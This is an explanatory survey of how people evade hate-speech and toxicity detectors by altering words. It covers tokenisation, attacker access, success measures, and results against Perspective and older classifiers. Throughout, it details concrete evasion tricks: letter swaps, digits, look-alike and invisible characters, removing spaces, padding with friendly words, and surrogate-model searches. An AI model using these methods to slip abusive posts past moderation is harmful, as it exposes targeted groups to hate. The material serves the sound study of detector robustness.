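# Evading hate-speech detectors by altering words: attack models, tweet datasets and how success is measured

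## How hate-speech detectors read text and why altered words can pass

A hate-speech detector is a program that scores a text for hatefulness or toxicity and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and online forums use detectors because people post far more than human moderators can read. To keep an abusive post up, some people change a letter, drop a space or swap a word before posting, hoping that the score will fall below the threshold but readers will still understand the message. Such a change is called a lexical perturbation. Whether it works depends largely on how the detector converts text into numbers.

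### Hateful, offensive and toxic text

Developers build detectors for different targets, whose names are easily confused. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Offensive text may be profane or aggressive without attacking anyone on such grounds. Toxicity is a broader term for rude or unreasonable comments. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that popularised the term, ties it to whether a comment is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a tool for measuring toxicity does not necessarily measure hate.

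Swearing can raise a detector's score even when the text isn't hateful. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common curse word to friendly sentences and ran both versions through Perspective, Jigsaw's scoring service. The score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, and the score for "Food is amazing" rose from 0.02 to 0.68. They also tested offensive but non-hateful tweets on five detectors that classified text only as "hate" or "not hate". Four of the five classified between 60% and 77% of the tweets as hate. An alteration that lowers a score may therefore have hidden only a swear word, rather than hateful content.

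### From text to score

A detector first cleans the text, typically by putting it in lower case and stripping punctuation. It then splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or characters, and turns the tokens into numbers. From these it computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, and compares the score with the threshold. In one of the simplest designs, logistic regression, each token carries a weight learned from labelled examples:

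score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + the sum of the weights of the tokens present

Here b is a constant that sets the score of a text in which no token affects the result. In an example with invented numbers, b is −2, "blockhead" has a weight of 4 and all other words have a weight of 0. For the mild insult "you are a blockhead", z is then 2 and the score is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the sentence.

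If one letter is changed to make "blocjhead", readers will still recognize the insult, but the word is no longer in a word-based model's fixed vocabulary. The model replaces it with an "unknown" token, the same one it uses for any rare surname or typo, so the insult is lost from its input. If the unknown token has a weight of zero, z drops to −2 and the score to 0.12.

The unknown token can also affect a detector's decision. Gröndahl and colleagues found that the fifth of their detectors had learned in training to associate it with harmless text. This detector had seemed unusually good at telling offence from hate, putting 89% of the offensive tweets in the non-hate class, but on average more than 40% of the words in each of those tweets were missing from its small vocabulary. With such a detector, garbling a word both removes evidence of hate and adds evidence that the text is harmless.

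A character-based model breaks the text into short overlapping runs of characters, or character n-grams. With runs of three, and an underscore to mark the edge of a word, "blockhead" yields nine:

_bl, blo, loc, ock, ckh, khe, hea, ead, ad_

Changing the k to a j removes the three runs that contain the k and leaves the other six. If the weight of 4 is spread evenly over the nine original runs and the unfamiliar new runs have zero weight, z is −2 + 4 × 6/9, or about 0.67, and the score is 0.66. The detector still flags the altered sentence at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 it would flag only the original. Real character models use runs of several lengths. The ones that Gröndahl and colleagues tested used runs of one to five characters, and changing a single letter can alter up to five of the five-character runs.

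Many later detectors use a transformer, such as Google's BERT. A transformer is a neural network that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts that vector based on the tokens around it. BERT splits text at white space and then cuts each word into subwords from a fixed list, taking the longest match from the left each time. "Blockhead" might become "block" and "head", while "blocjhead" might become "bloc", "j" and "head". The altered word produces no unknown token, but the model now receives "bloc", which means a political alliance, and a stray "j" in place of "block".

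In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), BERT splits the misspelling "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", whose vectors do not combine into anything close to the vector for "nature". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that multilingual BERT keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". In that comparison, such noise tended to affect tokenizers that keep familiar words whole more than those that use smaller pieces throughout, because breaking up a whole word changes the model's input more.

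Some typos do little harm. Adding an "s" to the end of "robustness" leaves the pieces "robust" and "ness" intact, as an example in *Adv-BERT* (2020) shows. The choice of word also matters. In the paper's test on the sentiment of film reviews, BERT classified 92.9% of clean sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 69.0% after one typo in the word to which the model was most sensitive, but only to 91.7% after one typo in the word to which it was least sensitive. In hateful text, the model will often be most sensitive to the slur or insult, which is also the word that someone trying to evade a detector would think of changing.

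One possible remedy is a model that reads only characters. *Char2Subword* (Aguilar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) notes that such models cope well with misspellings but have to process very long sequences and have more difficulty learning meaningful words. Developers also can't simply fit a new tokenizer to an existing model. In *Noisy Text Data*, BERT performed worse on noisy text when it was given whole words or character n-grams instead of its own subwords. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the subword tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes, which should preserve more of a misspelt word's identity.

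### Misses and false positives

A detector's decision on a post has four possible outcomes, two of them correct. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of hateful posts that the detector fails to flag, 20/100 or 20%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that it flags, 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it flags, 45/900 or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80/125 or 64%. If nobody has altered the posts yet, the 20% is the initial miss rate, *m*.

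Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more acceptable posts. On a real platform, where hate is rare, the wrongly flagged posts soon outnumber the hateful ones caught. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers labelled. At the invented error rates, a detector run on 100,000 posts with that share of hate would catch 232 of 290 hateful posts and flag about 4,990 acceptable ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. A platform therefore cannot counter evasion just by making its detector stricter.

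The detectors that Tonneau and colleagues ran on their tweets also had no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model that they asked for a plain verdict, reached high recall only at very low precision. Most false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough for deciding what human reviewers should look at first. If a platform orders its review queue this way, an altered post passes when it ranks too low for any reviewer to reach it, rather than when it scores below a fixed threshold.

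Evasion is only part of the reason hateful tweets stay online. In the audit, 80% of hateful tweets were still up five months after posting, whether or not their writers had tried to evade detection.

### Perspective, the standard target

Much of the research on evasion targets the Perspective API, an online service Jigsaw launched in 2017. A program sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 83 of which treat it mainly as a system to evaluate. Perspective appealed to researchers because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and needed no preparation of the text. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it, so a successful attack on it counted as an attack on a working product. Its numeric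 scores also let researchers measure the effect of each alteration.

A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object to the text. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections. Researchers also chose their own thresholds, often without reporting them. Gröndahl and colleagues counted a score below 0.40 as a success because Perspective at the time labelled such texts unlikely to seem toxic. With a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8, different texts would count as evasive.

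The model behind Perspective has changed, sometimes without notice. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a move to a model that reads bytes instead of subword tokens. The new model was tested on deliberately obscured but readable text, among other things, and did better than strong baselines. An attack's success against Perspective in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on the later service.

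Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a record of how it treated those texts, but nobody will be able to score newly altered texts after the shutdown.

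### What platforms use now

Large platforms have long combined automatic detectors with human reviewers, and they are now adding language models. A traditional detector infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a language model can take the written rules as part of its input. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI presented an open model that receives a policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a moderator can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI also conceded that detectors trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that running the new model on all content is slow and expensive.

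For that reason, older detectors are still in use. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower model examines. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour across the industry, with language models handling sarcasm, cultural nuance and other grey areas. A language model also works on tokens, but it was trained on a great deal of misspelt text and can use the rest of the sentence as context, so it may well recognise "blocjhead". However, it won't examine the post if a faster detector has already let it through.

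Meta has publicly gone furthest in shifting moderation to AI. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside moderation firms, keeping people for the most consequential decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by the summer these models had taken over half of the review requests that once went to people, and that Meta planned to reach nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

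How well this works is disputed. Meta says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists coded language among the known weaknesses of language models, whereas Meta expects its systems to keep up with changing code words and slang. Meta's figures don't measure how well the systems handle altered spelling. The early results it published in March cover scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and account theft, but not hate speech.

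Platforms' own statistics do not measure the miss rate, which is the share of all posted hate speech that goes undetected. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them through automated detection, according to TechArena (2026). Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok took down 96.3% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. Both figures cover only what TikTok removed, so they leave out hate speech that nobody caught.

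### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input designed to fool a machine-learning model. The term took hold in research on images. In a standard demonstration, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig, but after a researcher adds a faint pattern of noise, it labels the result an airliner with high confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. This is possible because a picture consists of many brightness values, and a researcher can change each one by less than the eye can detect.

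The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, since there is nothing halfway between a k and a j. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the developers of TextAttack, an open-source library for such attacks, concludes that two texts are truly indistinguishable only if they are the same text. An edited post can sometimes look unchanged on a screen, because computer character sets include look-alike letters and characters that do not print. But the underlying characters still differ, and a detector's cleaning step can convert or delete them.

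Researchers working on text have therefore had to settle for one of two kinds of similarity. Some attacks are designed to keep the text looking almost the same by changing only a few characters. Others are designed to preserve its meaning, as a paraphrase does. Someone evading a hate-speech detector needs a post that people can still read and still take as hateful, and neither kind of similarity guarantees that. Readers would probably still recognize "Blocjhead" as an insult. With three more letters changed, it might get a lower score from the detector, but readers might no longer recognize the insult.

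## What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Published attacks on hate-speech detectors differ in what the attacker can see and what counts as success, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows both. An attacker with a copy of the detector may test hundreds of spellings, while another might change a letter without being able to check the result. Success may mean any mistake by the detector, or only a readable insult that stays up.

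### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, split an attack into four parts: a goal, a transformation (the changes the attacker may make), a set of constraints and a search method. If F is the detector, x the seed text and x′ the altered text, the search looks for an x′ that the permitted changes can produce and for which

G(F, x′) and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true

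Here G stands for the goal and each C for one constraint.

The invented word-based detector from the previous section gives "you are a blockhead" a score of 0.88 and flags anything above 0.5. The attacker's goal is a score below 0.5. The transformation might be to replace one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. This yields "you are a blocjhead", but also "tou are a blockhead" and dozens of other versions, because a transformation produces candidates whether or not they lower the score.

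The constraints then rule out unsuitable candidates. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes four kinds. If the original is "You are a blockhead", then "You are a genius" would break a constraint on meaning, and "You are a blockheads" would break one on grammar. "Yuo rae a blcokhaed" would break a limit on how many characters may differ. "Thou art a blockhead" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks the fourth constraint, non-suspicion, because a reader may guess that someone has tampered with it.

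An attacker doesn't always need all four. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't care as long as they can read it. Similarly, a person posting hate for a sympathetic audience loses little from odd spelling, but the post fails if the insult is lost.

In experiments, software usually checks the constraints. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicTrap, an attack on toxicity detectors that may change at most 10% of the words in a text. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and a sentence-comparison model must rate the two texts at least 0.84 for similarity. These checks substitute for a human reader's judgement and can differ from it.

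The search decides which candidates to try, and in what order. A common method, greedy search with word importance ranking, first removes each word in turn to see how far the score falls, then alters the most important word. On the example sentence it would submit these texts:

| Text submitted | Score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| you are a blockhead | 0.88 | yes |
| are a blockhead | 0.88 | yes |
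| you a blockhead | 0.88 | yes |
| you are blockhead | 0.88 | yes |
| you are a | 0.12 | no |
| you are a blocjhead | 0.12 | no |

Each row is one query. For a text of n words, the attacker needs n + 1 queries before trying any real alteration. Other methods explore more combinations but need more queries. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, and genetic search keeps a population of them and combines the best. Against one of the detectors that Bespalov and colleagues tested, greedy search took about 48 queries per text on average, beam search 659 and genetic search 846.

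Separating the parts also helps explain why one attack beats another. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, had a higher reported success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic search. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues traced the difference to TextFooler's looser constraints and found that the genetic search succeeded more often when the constraints were equal.

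### One-sided and two-sided goals

Research on text classifiers in general mostly uses a two-sided goal, under which any change of class counts:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)

Researchers usually call this an untargeted attack, whereas a targeted one aims for a particular class. TextAttack's documentation lists 16 attacks on classifiers, 13 of them with only the untargeted goal. That goal suits a study of film reviews, where labelling praise as criticism is as much an error as the reverse.

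Someone evading a hate-speech detector wants only one kind of error, abusive text classified as harmless. Suppose someone deletes a space from "the crane lifted the block head first", giving "the crane lifted the blockhead first", and the detector's score jumps from 0.12 to 0.88. The detector now flags a harmless sentence about a crane, which counts as a success if the goal is to change the label in either direction. This weakness may harm an innocent writer who makes the same typo, but it hasn't let any abuse past the detector. A success rate that combines both kinds of error therefore doesn't measure evasion.

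ToxicTrap uses a one-sided goal:

F(x′) = benign and F(x) ≠ benign

The second condition excludes texts that the detector already missed. However, neither condition requires the seed text to actually be toxic. If the detector wrongly flagged the sentence about the crane and an alteration made it pass, both conditions would hold, even though the alteration only corrected a false positive. Bespalov and colleagues rule this out by attacking only texts that are labelled toxic and that the detector has classified correctly.

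The two goals also differ when a detector sorts texts into three classes, such as hateful, offensive and benign. Changing a text's label from "hateful" to "offensive" meets the two-sided goal but not ToxicTrap's. That change still helps the poster if the platform removes hateful posts but allows offensive ones, so on such a platform ToxicTrap's goal is stricter than necessary.

### Detectors with several labels

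Some detectors give a text a separate score for each of several labels, such as insult, threat and obscenity, and a text can carry more than one. If the platform acts on any one label, the attacker has to avoid all of them.

Suppose a detector with the labels benign, insult and threat scores the sentence "hide your biscuits, blockhead, or I'll eat them" at 0.9 for insult, 0.7 for threat and 0.1 for benign. Misspelling "blockhead" lowers the insult score to 0.2 and raises the benign score to 0.4, but the threat score stays at 0.7 because the threat to eat the biscuits is unchanged. The platform still flags the post, now as a threat rather than an insult.

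For such detectors, Bespalov and colleagues write the goal as

F_benign(x′) = 1, F_benign(x) = 0, and F_t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t

The last condition is needed because the detector computes each label separately, so the benign label can switch on while a toxic one is still on. ToxicTrap guides the search with the sum of the benign score and, for each toxic label, one minus that label's score. In the biscuit example, the misspelling raises this sum from 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5 to 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the search keeps it and goes on to the words that carry the threat. The search stops only when the benign score is above 0.5 and every toxic score is below 0.5.

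The platform also decides how many labels matter. If a publisher uses only Perspective's toxicity score and ignores the insult and threat scores that come with it, an evader has to lower only one score.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker's access to the detector determines what information can guide the search. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or none. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the detector's design but not its learned weights.

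**Full knowledge.** An attacker who has the invented detector can read off that "blockhead" has a weight of 4 and every other word has a weight of 0. A neural network has no such list, but an attacker who has the network can compute a gradient, which shows how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in each word's vector. HotFlip, a white-box attack surveyed by Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, uses the gradient to choose which characters to flip. Ranking words by gradient also reduces the number of queries. In the ToxicTrap tests, it lowered the average from about 48 to 27. These queries run on the attacker's own machine, so they use only computing time.

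An ordinary user doesn't have white-box access to a platform's private detector. Even if the platform uses an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, outsiders may not know the exact wording of the policy the platform gives it. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to learn how a detector would perform against the best-informed attacker.

**Scores.** An attacker who sees only the score can tell which changes help, even when no single change gets the text past the detector. Suppose "dunce" also has a weight of 4 in the invented detector. "You are a blockhead and a dunce" then scores 0.998, and removing either insult lowers the score to 0.88. The detector still flags the sentence, but the attacker learns from the drop that both words raise the score. The greedy search in the table works this way and takes tens of queries for a short text.

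Unlike Perspective, social networks don't normally show users such scores. If a newspaper's comment section uses Perspective, a commenter with access to the service can test drafts there without risking an account on the newspaper's site. But Perspective limits the number of queries, so Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) left it out when they used detectors to filter 13 million deleted tweets in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*. Commenters will no longer be able to test drafts this way once Perspective shuts down.

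If the attacker learns only whether the detector flagged a text, the sentence with two insults becomes much harder to attack. Removing any one of its seven words doesn't change the decision, so the attacker has to try removing pairs, of which there are 21, to discover that "blockhead" and "dunce" matter together. Rusert and colleagues didn't use a simple word-list detector to guide their attack because it returned only 0 or 1.

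Most of the query counts measured for this kind of access come from attacks on images. The first decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small change reliably. Recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

Any user of a platform has this access in principle, since they can see whether their post stays up. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) models the attacker as someone with an ordinary account who sees the moderation outcome and, on some services, a confidence score. But the outcome is a poor signal of whether an alteration worked. A post may disappear because another user reported it, or stay up for reasons unrelated to its spelling, as most of the hateful tweets did in the audit by Tonneau and colleagues. A poster who sees an altered insult survive therefore can't tell whether the original would have survived too.

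The attacker can instead run the search on a surrogate, a different detector from the target, and send only the finished text to the target. Rusert and colleagues removed words one at a time to find which most affected the surrogate's output, then tried up to 20 similar words in place of each until the surrogate no longer flagged the text. This lowered the targets' accuracy on offensive tweets by 11 to 46 percentage points, whereas accuracy fell close to zero when the surrogate and the target were the same detector.

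Searching with a surrogate model requires no queries to the target, and a user with some technical skill can do it with freely available models. A surrogate that resembles the target should work better. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows what data the target learned from can train a close imitation and query it without limit. The attacker can also train the surrogate on the target's answers, but collecting them requires queries to the target.

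**No access.** Anyone can alter a word without testing it anywhere, by using common sense to guess which word a detector is likely to react to or by copying spellings seen in other people's posts. Fixed recipes, such as the added word in Gröndahl and colleagues' *All You Need is "Love"*, also need no access.

### Testing on a live account

Most studies count all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misjudges the cost of attacking a real platform, where a harmless upload costs next to nothing but a flagged one can cost the attacker the account. They propose

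cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where the Qs are numbers of queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

By this measure the usual attacks do badly. Every decision-based attack that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on a standard image classifier had at least half of its queries flagged. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, an existing method needed 172 flagged queries per image, and their own variant needed 79. If each account is allowed seven violations, getting one image through takes 25 accounts with the existing method and 12 with theirs. This reduction may not carry over to text. Their method starts from a version of the image that passes and moves towards the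 original in tiny steps, so that most queries pass, and text doesn't allow steps that small.

The number seven comes from Facebook's penalties. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike brings a warning, the second to sixth temporarily remove features such as posting in groups, and the seventh stops the user from posting for a day. But under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, a user may face further 30-day bans on posting or lose the account after five strikes. Meta also tries to disable accounts that people open to get around a restriction.

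If the texts in the table had been hateful Facebook posts, and Meta had removed each one its detector flagged, the attacker would have received four strikes over a four-word sentence. At ToxicTrap's average of 48 queries, the attacker would receive 24 strikes for one post even if the detector flagged only half the queries, and would need four accounts if each allowed seven strikes. Facebook also would not have shown the scores that the search depends on.

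Attacks that rely on many queries returning the detector's score are useful for testing how fragile a detector is, but they don't realistically represent someone posting on a social network. A more realistic attacker tests wording on a surrogate model or not at all, perhaps with a few live attempts. The main exception is when a site uses a detector that the attacker can also query outside the site, such as Perspective.

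The little evidence about real evaders comes from another field, phishing detection, but it supports the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 as adversarial examples. The people behind these pages had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than an optimised search.

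## Altering characters and word boundaries

Someone who can't query a detector can still misspell a word or delete a space. Such changes take seconds, need no software and keep the post's wording. They work when they change the detector's tokens more than they change what a reader sees.

### What each change does to the tokens

A computer stores every character as a number, and a detector builds its tokens from those numbers rather than from the shapes on the screen. People can still recognize an altered word from its general shape and the rest of the sentence.

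Misspellings such as "blokchead" are still easy to read because readers depend less on the middle letters of a word than on the first and last. A digit can also replace a letter it resembles, as in "bl0ckhead". Readers take the zero for an o, but a detector has no basis for connecting the two characters if its training data didn't include that spelling.

Replacing a letter with a look-alike can leave a word visibly unchanged. For example, the Latin and Cyrillic letters a have the same shape but different character codes, so "blockhead" looks the same with a Cyrillic a. Some other characters have no width, such as one that marks where a long word may break across two lines. Inserting one in the middle of "blockhead" interrupts the word for the detector but not for the reader. Spaces are visible, but they matter more to a detector than to a person because many detectors use them to decide where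 words begin and end.

The table shows how these changes to "you are a blockhead" affect the invented word-based and character-based detectors from the first section. The character-based detector loses a ninth of the insult's weight for each original three-character run that a change removes.

| Change | What the reader sees | Score, word-based | Score, character-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | you are a blockhead | 0.88 | 0.88 |
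| Two letters swapped | you are a blokchead | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Digit for a letter | you are a bl0ckhead | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Look-alike letter | you are a blockhead | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Invisible character | you are a blockhead | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Space added | you are a block head | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Spaces removed | youareablockhead | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The word-based detector fails to recognize the insult in any of the altered versions, but the character-based one still flags them all at a threshold of 0.5. These scores assume that the detector's cleaning step doesn't undo any of the alterations.

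Subword models fall somewhere in between. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alikes on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. It attributes their effect to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. When 5% of the characters were replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts evaded detection. Replacing 20% raised this to 41%, and replacing more had no further effect. A hate-speech detector may need fewer changes, since its decision often depends mostly on one or two words. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite a 2024 attack that combined look-alikes with invisible characters. It cut the accuracy of a hate-speech detector using ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%.

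### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) described an early attack on a working product in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. In February 2017, shortly after Perspective's launch, they took nine sample sentences from its website and typed altered versions into the public demo there. Able to see only the scores, they tried small changes to the insulting words until the scores fell.

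Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 0.89 to 0.17. Adding a dot inside the same word lowered the score of "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" from 0.86 to 0.02. The nine sentences scored between 0.79 and 0.91 before alteration and between 0.02 and 0.20 afterwards. A change that worked on a word in one sentence was also likely to work on that word in another, so an attacker wouldn't have to find new changes for every post.

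Perspective also gave high scores to harmless sentences that contained the same words. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83, and none of the nine negated sentences scored below 0.65. Scores seem to have depended heavily on individual words, which is why altering one word could remove most of a sentence's score. Perspective was already fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words, but Hosseini and colleagues, unlike someone making a single typo, could try several changes and keep one that worked.

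When Gröndahl and colleagues retested Hosseini and colleagues' altered sentences in 2018, most scored much higher. A sentence about climate change, with a doubled letter in "idiot", went from 0.20 to 0.94, and the average for all nine altered sentences rose from 0.14 to 0.72. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Jigsaw had updated the model in the meantime.

The update didn't remove the effect entirely. Putting a dot in "stupid" still lowered one sentence's score from 0.92 to 0.38, and another altered sentence fell from 0.97 to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, only one of the nine altered sentences would have evaded detection, but with a threshold of 0.8, six would have. All nine originals scored at least 0.88.

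### Seven detectors and six alterations

Nine sentences are too few to compare kinds of alteration. In their main experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues applied six automatic alterations to the hateful texts in several test sets and ran the altered texts through seven detectors from earlier research. Two detectors worked on characters and were trained on Wikipedia comments containing personal attacks, while the other five worked on words and were trained on tweets.

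One alteration swapped two inner letters in words of at least four letters. Another replaced certain letters with digits. A third split each content word at a random point, and a fourth removed every space from the text. The last two appended 10 to 50 words to the unchanged text. One took them from a list of common English words, and the other from common words in the non-hateful part of the detector's training data.

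Gröndahl and colleagues reported F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of hateful texts flagged, FP the number of acceptable texts flagged and FN the number of hateful texts missed. The hypothetical detector in the first section, with 80 true positives, 45 false positives and 20 false negatives, has an F1 of 0.71. If an alteration cuts the true positives to 20 and the false positives stay at 45, F1 falls to 0.24. With no true positives, F1 is zero. The experiment did not alter the acceptable texts, so any fall in F1 comes from additional false negatives.

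| Detector and training data | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Simple neural network, characters (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, words (hateful tweets against all others) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
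| CNN+GRU, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, words (tweets about refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, words (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression, words (three classes of tweets) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that take the order of words into account. That didn't protect them when the words themselves became unrecognisable.

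Removing spaces did the most damage to the word-based detectors. It turns a whole tweet into one long unknown word, so the classification depends only on how the detector handles unknown words. All five treated them as harmless, and their F1 scores fell to 0.00 or 0.01. The character-based detectors' scores fell from 0.75 to about 0.55. These detectors could still use character sequences inside words but lost every sequence that marked the beginning or end of a word, and Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that those were especially informative. Adding spaces did no measurable harm to the character-based detectors. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) also lists removing spaces and inserting underscores among its most effective single changes.

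Replacing letters with digits hurt the word-based detectors more than swapping letters did. One likely reason is that the swaps left words of up to three letters intact, along with any evidence they carried. The digit replacements were also easier to undo, since they were fixed and a detector could convert the digits back. Retraining on altered texts repaired much of the damage from most changes, but not when spaces were removed and the detector was word-based.

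Character-based detectors did better, but the comparison was unequal because none of the word-based ones was trained on the Wikipedia comments. Training data did affect the results. When common words were added, the CNN+GRU design still had an F1 of 0.64 if trained on racist and sexist tweets, but only 0.18 if trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims. A difference in data can't easily explain the result for removed spaces, though, because removing them left the word-based detectors with a single unknown token.

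Gröndahl and colleagues also didn't test the altered texts on readers. They judged that people could recover a message without spaces, with some effort. That is plausible for "youareablockhead" but less certain for a long comment that someone is scrolling past. The seven detectors are also outdated. They all predate BERT, and most current detectors would split a long unknown word into smaller pieces instead of discarding it.

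### Why adding a friendly word works

Adding words leaves the hateful text itself unchanged, but it hurt the performance of both character-based detectors more than any misspelling did (see the two columns for added words).

This works because logistic regression sums the weights of all tokens. Suppose "love" has a weight of −3 in the invented word-based detector because it appeared mostly in friendly training texts. Adding it to the end of "you are a blockhead" lowers z from 2 to −1 and the score from 0.88 to 0.27. The insult is still in the input, but the friendly word outweighs it.

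Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as deciding by prevalence instead of presence. A classifier picks the class that the text as a whole most resembles, which is the right approach for many tasks. If someone adds several paragraphs about football to a short article about cooking, the result is mostly about football, and a program that sorts articles by topic should reclassify it. Similarly, a film review becomes more favourable if someone adds enough praise.

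A post that contains a hateful sentence is hateful, however friendly the rest of it is. A classifier that weighs hateful and friendly evidence against each other doesn't account for this. Spam filters have the same problem, and spammers were padding messages with innocent words long before researchers tried it on hate-speech detectors. A plain list of forbidden words is immune to padding because it flags those words whatever surrounds them, but such lists perform poorly on their own.

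The one detector that was hardly affected by added words supports the explanation. It sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, and most of its training tweets were offensive. Friendly words are not typical of offensive tweets, so adding them was unlikely to move a text from the hateful class to the offensive one.

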